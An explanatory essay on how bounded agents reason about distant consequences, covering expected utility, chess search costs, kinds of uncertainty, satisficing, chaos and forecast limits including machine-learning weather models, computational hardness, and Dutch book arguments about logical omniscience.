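# How bounded agents reason about consequences too distant to compute

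## What does it mean for a consequence to be too far ahead to compute?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between actions. An agent is anything that makes such choices, such as a person, a firm or a machine. On one widely held view, an agent should judge each action by its consequences. But every real agent is bounded, meaning that it has limited information, memory and computing time, so it can work out an action's consequences only so far ahead. That limit is called its horizon. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all worked on what a bounded agent should do about consequences beyond its horizon.

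The usual standard for these choices is expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it is still the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, although problems such as infinite value and imprecise probabilities have produced rivals. An older article in the encyclopedia under the same title has a simple example. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella. Her credence in rain, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.6. Her utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is by her own lights, are 0 for getting wet, 10 for staying dry with nothing to carry, and 5 for staying dry with an umbrella in hand. Leaving the umbrella at home has two possible outcomes, and its expected utility is the value of each, weighted by its probability, added up:

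0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, so she should take it. In general, the expected utility of an act A is the sum of P(o) × U(o) over all possible outcomes o, where P(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A and U(o) is the utility of o.

With these utilities, taking the umbrella is better whenever her credence in rain is above 0.5, so a mistaken credence does harm only if it is on the wrong side of 0.5. She also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. If the three utilities are 2, 8 and 4, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so she should leave it.

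The sum is easy because the example ends with the walk. A soaked walker might catch a cold, miss a week of work and lose a client, and each of these would need its own credence and utility. The definition of expected utility does not specify how far ahead to follow such consequences.

### A game with nothing hidden

Chess players cannot calculate every consequence of a move, even though the rules are fixed, nothing is left to chance and both players can see the whole board. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913, as Schwarz recounts in the textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality*, that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force a draw. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could in principle find out which is true by listing every possible game to its end and working backwards from the results. Between two players of unlimited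 intellect, he wrote, the game would end before the first move, with either a resignation or an agreed draw.

Distant consequences are hard to compute because the number of possible sequences of moves multiplies with each move. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so looking 10 single moves ahead, five by each side, means examining 35¹⁰ positions, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. A computer that examines a billion positions a second needs 32 days. Looking two single moves further multiplies the work by 1,225, so the search takes about 107 years. Shannon used a lower figure of about 30 legal moves, based on counts from master games. With his figure, the two searches take about a week and 17 years, but each extra move still makes the search 30 times as long.

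Shannon assumed that a whole chess game lasts 40 moves by each side, with roughly 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, which gives 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would, he wrote, need "over 10⁹⁰ years" to choose its first move. That is a large understatement, because his own figures give about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. Even a machine a billion times faster would need about 3 × 10⁹⁷ years.

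Chess programs avoid exhaustive search by pruning lines that cannot change the choice. Once one reply refutes a move, the program can ignore the other replies to it. In the best case, the standard method, called alpha-beta pruning, reduces the 10-move search to about 105 million positions, which the same computer can examine in a tenth of a second. The number of positions still grows exponentially, however, and at 24 moves even the best case takes more than 200 years. Human players skip far more lines. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon estimated that eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100. He tried this on only two positions, and the method finds a good move but does not guarantee the best one. Programs also stop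 at a chosen depth and use an evaluation function, a quick estimate of how good a position is, instead of searching further.

A consequence is too far ahead to compute when the agent knows no way to reach it except through the intermediate steps, and there are more of those than it has time for. Some distant results can be computed without going through the steps. In Nim, for example, two players take turns removing matches from piles. You can find out who will win by writing the number of matches in each pile in binary, one under another, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches are 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move would lose. The same check works on piles of a million matches, where the game could last for an enormous number of turns. Shannon thought that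 chess would probably never have such a formula, because its rules are too arbitrary and complicated, and there are proofs that prediction is hard for some other problems.

Consequences are even harder to compute in ordinary life than in chess. Schwarz imagines a world that can be in only 100 different states at any moment. It has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible histories ten moments long, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would take about 3,200 years to check them all. Real situations have far more than 100 states, and the agent, unlike a chess player, isn't given the rules.

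### Three kinds of ignorance

A chess player who cannot tell whether a position is won has all the information she needs and lacks only the calculation. An agent can also fail to foresee consequences for other reasons, which need different remedies, and a trip to the shops has examples of each.

Empirical uncertainty means not knowing a fact about the world that more observation could reveal. The shopper does not know whether the shop still has soap, but could find out by phoning.

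Logical uncertainty is not knowing what follows from facts one already has, because one has not done the calculation. For example, a shopper may know the price of every item in her basket but not know whether the total is less than the £20 in her pocket until she adds them up.

Unawareness is failing to conceive of a possible outcome, or conceiving of it only coarsely. For example, a woman buys scented soap for a friend and has never heard of perfume allergies. She has no credence about whether the soap will give her friend a rash, not even a low one.

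Logical uncertainty is the strangest of these from the standpoint of probability theory. Schwarz offers the reader £100 to find the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic the reader already accepts. The rules of probability require high confidence in whatever follows from a few near-certainties, so the reader ought to be confident of this answer, but almost nobody is. An agent that fully met this requirement would be logically omniscient, meaning that it would know every consequence of its beliefs.

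People fall short of that even with a small number of beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak about checking whether 140 logically independent beliefs contradict one another. The check involves about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases and would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. The article describes the cases as pairs of beliefs, which must be a mistake, since 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The number of cases is instead 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.

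Of the three kinds of uncertainty, a computer with unlimited speed and memory would remove only logical uncertainty. With one, the shopper would know at once what her basket cost, and the chess player would know whether to resign. The shopper would still be uncertain about the soap on the shelf, because the computer could only draw conclusions from her evidence, and she hasn't looked at the shelf. It also wouldn't warn her about the allergy, because it could only work through the possibilities in its description of the problem, and the allergy isn't one of them.

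Some cases fall on the border between logical uncertainty and unawareness. Schwarz mentions a person who walks along the highway because it does not occur to him that he could take a nicer route through the park. If he knows the park and its paths, he would find the route by searching his knowledge thoroughly, so his oversight is closer to logical uncertainty. An agent is unaware of a possibility in the strict sense only when the agent's information and concepts do not contain it.

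In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon similarly traced people's lack of omniscience to not knowing all the alternatives, uncertainty about outside events, and inability to calculate consequences. The first item concerns overlooked options more than overlooked outcomes, but Simon had already addressed outcomes in 1955, when he complained that the classical theory of choice has no room for "unanticipated consequences".

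Distant consequences usually involve all three problems at once. A council planning a bridge does not know how many people will live in the town in eighty years. It may not have worked out what its own traffic model implies for that date, and it cannot list the effects of vehicles that nobody has invented.

### A standard for acts and a procedure for choosing them

Expected utility is a standard for ranking acts. It determines which act a person should choose but leaves open how she reaches that choice. On the way to the shop, for example, she could at any moment turn round, start running, check her laces or hum the national anthem. Schwarz rejects some writers' reading that the theory requires her to list all such options and work out the expected utility of each.

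Calculating is itself an act that takes time and effort. Suppose turning left is worth 10, turning right is worth 8, and calculating which is better subtracts 1. Someone who calculates first and then turns left ends up with 9, so turning left without calculating ranks higher under the standard. That ranking is correct, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know which turn is worth 10.

Schwarz gives a two-part answer to how anyone could meet the standard except by luck, though it is only part of his account. The theory's idealised agents have nothing to calculate, because they are already certain of everything their evidence entails. For real people, he points to habits, plans and obedience to orders, which take little thought and can reliably lead to the act people would have chosen after a full calculation. This is convincing for brushing one's teeth but less so for remote consequences,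 because people correct their habits by seeing the results, and results that arrive a century later come too late to correct anything.

Simon studied the decision procedure itself. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. *Rationality, bounded* (Simon, 2008) defines it as rational choice that takes into account the decision-maker's limits of knowledge and computational capacity. His best-known proposal is satisficing, in which the agent looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches its aspiration level, a threshold for what counts as good enough. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Simon's example is selling a house to buyers who turn up on different days. To compute the best price to hold out for today, the seller would need the probability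 distribution of offers on every later day. A satisficing seller starts with a high price, adjusts it in response to the offers that arrive, and sells to the first buyer who meets it, "without ever making probability calculations".

A bounded agent can also simplify the problem until it can solve it exactly. Simon and three colleagues did this for a factory that had to plan production when future sales were uncertain. They assumed that all costs were quadratic. The best plan then depended only on the average of the sales forecast, so the planner could ignore the rest of the probability distribution. This plan was optimal for the simplified factory but, as Simon put it, at best satisfactory for the real one. He thought neither route was better in general.

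Some economists thought the old theory could account for all this. George Stigler treated search as one more cost and had the agent search until the cost of looking further equalled the expected gain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes this sort of constrained optimisation as commonplace in economics. Simon objected that it requires the agent to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation that was already too complex for it. His objection is strong, but satisficing also has difficulty with distant consequences. The house seller can see what an offer is worth on the day it arrives, but an agent whose options will pay off decades later has to forecast those results before it can tell whether any option is good enough.

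## Why do forecasts get worse with distance?

Most forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, for four separate reasons. Small errors in the starting data can grow. Present data can lose their connection with the later state. The calculation can become too long to finish. And for some processes, there seems to be no way to calculate a late stage without working through every earlier one.

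### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic system, two almost identical states soon develop in very different ways, even though both follow the same exact laws. The atmosphere is a well-studied example. No instruments measure it perfectly, so a forecaster always starts from a state slightly different from the true one, and while the difference is small it grows exponentially. After a time t, an initial error e has become

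e × exp(L × t)

where L is the growth rate. Mathematicians call L the Lyapunov exponent, and Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, use it in this way to measure how fast neighbouring paths separate. Let S be the error at which the forecast becomes worthless. Setting the expression equal to S and solving for the time gives the horizon:

T = ln(S/e) / L

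Suppose that errors double every 2 days, which makes L about 0.35 per day, and that the initial error is a thousandth of S. The forecast then lasts about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten more doublings, or another 20 days. A one-year forecast would need an initial error of about 10⁻⁵⁵ of S.

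The formula is an approximation, because errors grow more slowly once they are large. In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reported that small errors generally doubled every two to four days in the large computer models of his day.

In 1969 Lorenz proposed that in the atmosphere L depends on the size of the error, which limits how far better measurements can extend the horizon. If L were the same for errors of every size, there would be no such limit. Errors in small features, such as single clouds, double much faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems, and they spread from small features to large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors take four days to spread from patterns 500 km wide to patterns 1,000 km wide, two days to spread from 250 km to 500 km, one day from 125 km to 250 km, and so on. A forecaster who measures everything down to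 500 km can then predict the 1,000 km patterns for four days. Measuring down to 250 km gives six days, and down to 125 km gives seven. The sum 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … never reaches eight, so no measurements, however fine, would give an eight-day forecast.

This is a stronger claim than ordinary chaos. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* points out that Lorenz's well-known 1963 model could not show such a limit, because its equations do not describe how flows of different sizes interact. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the 1969 model is that it uses equations for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for the "5/3" spectrum, a distribution of energy across scales. The distribution matters because the series adds up to a finite time only if the steps shorten quickly enough.

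Later simulations added physical detail to the argument. In the account summarised by Selz and Craig (2026) in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tiny errors first grow in areas of rising, condensing air and completely scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Gravity waves then spread these errors, which reach even planet-sized patterns after about two weeks. Better measurements still help for now, because today's forecasts start with errors too large for this process to matter much. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that it would dominate only once initial errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly found that errors in the large patterns may often be what limits regional forecasts.

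### Machine learning and the two-week limit

Machine-learning weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be forecast. These neural networks learn from decades of data how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, and produce longer forecasts by using each result as the next starting point. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used Google DeepMind's GraphCast to search for starting states that would have produced better forecasts. They ran a forecast from the recorded state, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times over longer and longer periods. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the average error at day ten fell by 86%, and every case improved by at least 77%. In 61 cases optimised over 32 days, forecasts of the large-scale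 pressure pattern met the usual standard of usefulness for 27.5 days and remained detectably better than the unadjusted ones until day 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments to the starting states depend on the weather being forecast. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such states exist. They think the simplest explanation is that the atmosphere's large patterns are predictable for at least a month and that small-scale errors affect them only weakly.

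Their own checks weaken this reading. Correcting the starting state should help any good model, but the adjusted states cut the error at day four by only 21% in another model, Pangu-Weather, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Part of the gap may arise because Pangu-Weather cannot take in all of the adjusted data. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, fitted separately to each of 36 starting dates, also cut the error at day ten by 86%. Fitting a forecast to known weather therefore doesn't show whether the starting data or the model was at fault. They now say they are less sure of their earlier interpretation because they cannot tell where real correction ends and overfitting begins, meaning tuning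 a forecast to one stretch of weather in a way that doesn't help with others. The starting state contains 10.8 million adjustable numbers, and in a chaotic model tiny changes to them have large effects weeks later, so a search done with hindsight has a lot of freedom to fit the known weather.

It is also doubtful whether these models contain the fast-growing small errors on which Lorenz's limit depends. Selz and Craig started six of them from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement uncertainty and compared the results with those of a physics-based model. None reproduced the expected growth in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid early growth, while in others the growth came from numerical noise and sometimes depended on the type of processor used. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues examined four models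 that generate many alternative forecasts. Errors moved to larger scales over time, but the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors well. The finding about early growth rests mainly on one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, because the other three began with small-scale errors already near their maximum.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, blame the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training twelve networks of the same design on more or less complete data. The network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but showed no rapid growth of tiny errors. The network trained on the most complete data showed this growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. They found a similar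 trade-off among the published versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that advances 24 hours at a time stays skilful for 9.3 days. Small errors grow much faster in the version that advances one hour at a time, but it stays skilful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less conclusive because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and produces unrealistic variation at the smallest scales.

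If this explanation is right, the models forecast large patterns well partly because they leave out the small ones, and they are poor evidence about how fast small errors grow in the real atmosphere. A forecasting limit well beyond two weeks remains possible, but all the month-long forecasts that support it were fitted with hindsight.

### Information that runs out

Present data can also lose their value because the process itself is random. Even a forecaster who measures today's state perfectly and knows the exact probabilities that govern the process may be unable to say much about a distant date.

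Peter Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, a preprint by an independent researcher, measures this with information theory. He scores forecasts by logarithmic loss: a forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened loses −log p, so confident mistakes cost the most. The forecastability of a quantity Y at a distance h, given the information I available at time t, is

F(h) = H(Yₜ₊ₕ) − H(Yₜ₊ₕ | Iₜ)

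The first H is the average loss of a forecaster who always states the base rate, which is how often each outcome occurs overall. The second is the average loss of a forecaster who states the true probabilities given the present data. Their difference is the mutual information between the present data and the later state.

In a hypothetical town, it rains on half of all days, and each day has a 90% chance of being like the day before. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain has a log loss of 1 bit a day. One who knows today's weather and gives a 90% chance that tomorrow will be like today loses 0.47 bits on average, so forecastability one day ahead is 0.53 bits. After h days, the chance that the weather matches today's is ½ + ½ × 0.8ʰ, which is 66% at five days and 55% at ten. Forecastability falls to 0.08 bits at five days and 0.008 bits at ten.

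Catt's main result is that no method can beat the base rate by more than F(h) on average. Any forecaster's expected loss is the second H plus a non-negative penalty for the difference between the stated and true probabilities. A better method can reduce the penalty, but reducing the second H requires better information. Catt acknowledges that the mathematics is standard. His contribution is to apply it to each distance separately, so that a forecaster can see where further work might help.

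Forecastability need not fall steadily with distance. Catt gives the example of a monthly series with a strong yearly cycle, in which present data are informative one to four months ahead, nearly useless from five to ten, and informative again from eleven to thirteen. In 1975, Lorenz similarly separated the periodic part of a series, such as the seasons, from the rest. The periodic part can be extrapolated far ahead. The predictability of the rest shrinks to zero with distance, whatever method the forecaster uses, as long as measurements are imperfect.

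A small gain in bits can still matter to a decision. Evidence that raises the probability of a dam failure from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 barely changes the average loss, but it could justify moving the people who live below the dam.

The bound also doesn't account for how much calculation a forecast requires, which can make the forecast infeasible even when no information is missing, as in chess.

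### Calculations that grow too fast

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the work of solving it grows with its size, n. They usually count a problem as tractable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight, but it squares an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

Chess has too many variations to search exhaustively, but that alone does not rule out a faster method. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for chess generalised to a board of n by n squares, deciding whether White can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Some problems in that class provably need exponential time, so this one does too, and no method can settle every position in a time that grows only as a power of n.

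Forecasting under uncertainty can also be hard to compute. A Bayesian network represents a situation as variables joined by arrows, with a table giving each variable's probabilities for every state of the variables that point to it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. His proof turns a logic puzzle into a network by making each of the puzzle's n true-or-false statements a fair coin and adding a final variable that is true exactly when the coins satisfy all the puzzle's conditions. The probability that this variable is true equals the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so anyone who could calculate it quickly could quickly tell whether the puzzle had a solution. Simulating the coins a few thousand times would estimate the probability to within a few percentage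 points, but could not distinguish one solution in 2ⁿ from none.

Choosing actions is harder still when the agent sees only part of the situation. A doctor who knows a disease only through a test at each visit needs a plan for every possible series of results. With two possible results per visit, 20 visits allow about a million series and 40 visits about a trillion. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that such planning, over a limited number of steps, is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve when its memory can grow only as a fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. They also showed that the problem becomes tractable if the agent can see the full state, because it then needs only one best action for each state at each step, however it got there.

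Most researchers expect that NP-hard and PSPACE-complete problems need exponential time, but nobody has proved it. All three results concern the worst cases as problems grow, so they don't apply to the ordinary 8 by 8 board, which has a fixed size, and they don't show that typical cases are hard. In a Bayesian network with at most one route between any two variables, for example, exact calculation is quick when each variable depends on only a few others. The results also don't rule out good approximate answers. Chess programs beat every human player without solving the game. But typical cases may still be hard, and someone who faces a new problem often can't tell in advance whether it will be.

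### Processes with no known shortcut

Even when each step of a process is easy to compute, there may be no way to skip any. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram called this computational irreducibility in the 1980s. His favourite example, Rule 30, starts with one black cell in a row of white ones and produces each new row from the last. The colour of a new cell depends on the three nearest cells in the row above. The new cell is black if the left one is black and the other two are white, or if the left one is white and at least one of the other two is black. The result looks random, and working out row n directly means filling in about n² cells. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell of the middle column must take at least about n steps.

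Rule 90, which is nearly identical, does have a shortcut. In Rule 90, a new cell is black if exactly one of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours was black. Comparing binary digits, much as in Nim, gives the colour of any cell in the pattern. Failing to find a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

No method can predict what every computer program will output after t steps while taking far fewer than t steps itself. To prove this, suppose such a method existed. Someone could then write a program that uses the method to predict its own output and outputs the opposite before the t steps are up, which would make the prediction wrong. A faster method might still work for most of the programs that anyone cares about.

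When predicting events requires simulating them step by step, a forecast is useful only if the simulation runs faster than the events. Lorenz noted in 1975 that large atmospheric models generally ran at most about a hundred times faster than real time, so simulating a century would have taken at least a year.

### When the distant future is easier to predict

Some distant facts are easier to predict than nearer ones. How hot a cup of coffee will be in five minutes depends on the cup, the draught and the coffee's starting temperature, but by tomorrow the coffee will be at room temperature. In a system that settles into an equilibrium like this, errors in the starting data affect the forecast less as time passes.

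Averages can be predictable too. In the town where each day has a 90% chance of being like the last, today's weather is useless for predicting day 1,000. Yet there is about a 96% chance that between 40% and 60% of the next 1,000 days will be rainy, and the same chance that between 49% and 51% of the next 100,000 days will be.

Climate is an average of this kind, and Lorenz distinguished two ways of predicting it. The first is to forecast how the statistics of the weather will change from one period to the next. The second is to predict how they would differ under different conditions, such as a doubled concentration of carbon dioxide, which does not depend on the order in which particular states of the weather occur. An agent choosing between actions wants to know something close to the second, because it is comparing what would happen under each alternative.

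Lorenz argued that long-term averages also become unpredictable at a great enough distance, though perhaps much later than daily weather does. Annual averages, for example, might be predictable two years ahead but not ten. He also suspected that the climate might keep one set of statistics for a very long time and then switch to another, as between ice ages and the warmer periods that separate them. A long record from one such period would be a poor guide to the next. Even so, he thought one could make an excellent forecast a century ahead by predicting that the next ice age would not yet have begun, with a "bare possibility" of being wrong.

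## Why should such an agent reason in probabilities?

An agent that cannot compute where its actions lead still has to choose one of them, and waiting is a choice too. The usual argument that it should reason in probabilities starts from this fact:

1. The agent must act, although it does not know how each action will turn out.
2. Every action gives up value in some possible outcomes to gain value in others, so by choosing, the agent sets a rate of exchange between them.
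3. An agent should not accept a set of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.
4. Only rates that obey the rules of probability protect it from every such set.

The agent's trade-offs should therefore obey the rules of probability, even if it never thinks of a number. For the walker, leaving the umbrella at home risks 5 units of utility to gain 5, which amounts to a bet against rain at even odds. Similarly, a council that pays for a bridge now is betting on the next eighty years of traffic.

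### The Dutch book argument

The fourth premise comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the Dutch book argument in the 1920s and 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. According to *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020), someone with credence p in a claim should be willing to pay any amount below p × S for a bet that pays S if the claim is true and nothing if it is false.

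Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.5 that it will stay dry. She pays $6.90 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains and $4.90 for one that pays $10 if it doesn't. She has spent $11.80 and will collect $10 whether or not it rains, so she is certain to lose $1.80. If her two credences added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could profit by buying the same two bets from her.

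De Finetti also proved the converse, that some credences are safe from every Dutch book. If the possible worlds (the complete ways things might be) are given weights that add up to 1, an agent is safe when its credence in each claim equals the total weight of the worlds where that claim is true. The familiar rules of probability follow. For example, a claim that is true in every world gets credence 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of the credences in each.

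Critics reply that a sensible person can refuse to bet. Refusing would save the woman's money, but her valuations would still be inconsistent, because she values the two bets together at $12 when they are worth exactly $10.

Pettigrew does not himself endorse Dutch book arguments, and he also presents an argument by the philosopher James Joyce that involves no betting. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. One way to measure inaccuracy is to add up the squared distance of each credence from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false. The woman's credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain have an inaccuracy of 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it stays dry. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would lower these to 0.32 and 0.72.

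Both arguments support only the requirement that an agent's probabilities be consistent with each other. Someone who is 99% confident that it will snow in the Sahara tomorrow and 1% confident that it won't is consistent, even though snow there is very unlikely.

### Logical omniscience

These arguments require logical omniscience because the possible worlds in them are the logically possible ones. Whatever follows from the agent's knowledge is true in every world that fits that knowledge, so the agent must give it a credence of 1.

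The definition of pi settles whether its millionth decimal digit is 7, so the only coherent credences in that claim are 0 and 1. The digit is 1, so the right credence is 0. Someone who has not looked it up will probably say 0.1. At that credence she would pay 90 cents for a bet that returns $10 if the digit is 7, even though the bet loses in every logically possible world.

Yet 0.1 is the sensible betting rate. The digit 7 occurs 99,800 times in the first million decimals of pi, so an agent who paid 90 cents at every place for a bet that pays $10 if the digit is 7 would spend $900,000 and collect $998,000. A bookmaker who had computed the digits could win money from her, but so could one who knew tomorrow's weather, and we don't consider it irrational for her to be uncertain about rain.

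Leonard Savage's 1954 book gave expected utility theory its best-known axioms. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he worried that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi could fully comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

### Probabilities that change through thought

The British statistician I. J. Good had already proposed a remedy in 1950. Under a standard rule of probability, if H implies E, the probability of E given H is 1. Good replaced "H implies E" with "we have seen that H implies E". The axioms of arithmetic imply every digit of pi, but Good's rule allows an agent to assign an intermediate probability to a claim about a digit until someone has calculated that digit.

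Under this rule, probabilities can change through thought alone. Suppose someone wonders whether 82,717, the number that Schwarz asked his readers to factorise, is prime. About one in eleven numbers of that size is prime, so she might start with a credence of 0.09. Noticing that the number is odd doubles this to 0.18. Finding that 3 does not divide it raises her credence to 0.26, and ruling out 5 raises it to 0.33. Then she finds the two factors, and her credence drops to 0. She has observed nothing new, since she knew the number from the start. Good called such probabilities "dynamic" in a 1977 paper on computer chess.

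Chess players already use something similar. They measure an advantage in pawns and usually count a bishop as worth about 3.25 of them. Good read these scores as statements about the odds of winning, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, with draws left aside. If an extra pawn triples the odds, two pawns multiply them by 9 and a bishop multiplies them by

3^3.25 ≈ 35.5

From an even position, an extra pawn raises the chance of winning from 50% to 75%, and an extra bishop raises it to about 97%. Each extra pawn multiplies the odds, so it adds less to the chance of winning when a player is already far ahead. A player who is a bishop up gains less than two percentage points from another pawn. The factor of 3 is an assumption, and it should depend on the players. Beginners, for example, lose pieces so often that a single pawn can't change their odds much.

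Good claimed that the purpose of analysing a position is to improve such estimates. A player who counts the pieces and finds herself a bishop up starts with odds of 35.5 to 1. After ten minutes' thought, she sees that the bishop is trapped and that she will lose it for nothing, which brings the odds back to about even, although no piece has moved. Analysis that reaches checkmate would replace the odds with certainty, but a bounded agent can still benefit from analysis that stops far short of it whenever a better estimate leads to a better move.

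Good's rule determines when an agent must be certain, but not what its credence should be before then. By changing the usual rule, Good also loses part of the Dutch book argument's support, because the usual form of the argument defends the rule he gave up.

### Weaker rules for limited reasoners

Ian Hacking repaired the argument in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), where he started from Savage's example and replaced logical possibility with personal possibility. In Pettigrew's version, a world is personally possible for someone if she has not yet ruled it out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. A set of bets then shows that she is irrational only if it loses in every world that is still possible for her. If she has not computed the millionth digit of pi, worlds with each of the ten digits are still possible for her, so she can coherently have a credence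 of 0.1 in each digit.

Pettigrew extends this to learning. Suppose a chess player has a credence of 1/4 that best play will cost her a bishop, 2/3 that it will lead to an exchange of queens, and 3/4 that at least one of these will happen. These credences imply the following weights:

| What best play leads to | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only the loss of the bishop | 1/12 | 1/10 |
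| Only the exchange of queens | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither | 3/12 | 3/10 |

She then works out that both cannot happen. She removes that possibility and scales up the other weights in proportion, as she would after an observation. Her credence in losing the bishop falls from 1/4 to 1/10, and her credence in the exchange of queens falls from 2/3 to 3/5. Pettigrew shows that any other plan for responding to the discovery would expose her to a Dutch book made up of bets placed before and after the discovery.

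This approach permits too much. If the player has not noticed how "at least one of these will happen" relates to the two separate claims, every combination of true and false is personally possible, so any credences are coherent. She may even be less confident that at least one will happen than that she will lose the bishop. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that on Hacking's view people count as rational as long as they are unaware of their incoherence.

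Pettigrew answers that we can still criticise the player for not thinking, if thinking would have improved her decisions enough to justify the effort. A logic teacher has no excuse for doubting a simple theorem, while a first-year student may have one. An agent with unlimited computing power could reason without effort, so it should know all of logic. This explains well why logical omniscience seems right for ideal agents and wrong for people. But the criticism then depends on the player's own credences about what more thought would achieve, and if these are badly wrong, she can be careless without breaking any rule.

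Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, argue that earlier proposals either keep an unrealistic ideal or abandon logical competence. They put Hacking's proposal in the second group. Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal is an example of the first. It confines the agent to the sentences that matter for the problem at hand and lets it be unsure whether one of them entails another. But even a few sentences can be combined into enormously complicated ones, and Garber's agent must be certain of every combination that is true by its form alone.

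Skipper and Bjerring show that even if we require an agent to make only the obvious inferences, we still require full logical omniscience. A long proof is a chain of short, obvious steps. If the agent must always accept whatever follows by one obvious step from what it already accepts, it must accept every step to the end of the proof, even when the proof establishes the millionth digit of pi.

Skipper and Bjerring's own solution is to describe an agent by the number of inferences, n, that it can perform. If B follows from A within n steps, and the agent has a credence of 0.7 in A, then it can reach a credence of at least 0.7 in B by reasoning. Until it has done that reasoning, its credence in B can be anything. Being able to make each inference in a chain no longer implies being able to make them all, because two inferences that are each within reach may together take too many steps. However,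 "A and B" may be false in some of the worlds the agent considers even though A and B are both true there, so Skipper and Bjerring have to redefine conditional probability to keep Bayes' theorem.

The philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that such a model describes what an agent can infer but not what it should. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory doesn't need to cover this, since an agent that drew every conclusion within reach would fill its mind with trivialities. Their reply is reasonable, but an agent with limited time still needs advice on which conclusions to draw.

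Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* describes another dispute, over which of an agent's limits should count as excuses. Jennifer Carr defends ideal theories by arguing that more realistic ones excuse a poor memory but not a bias, and that only convention separates the two. David Thorstad answers that the excuses should be the fixed features of an agent's cognitive architecture, such as its working memory capacity. On his view, what is rational varies from one agent to another.

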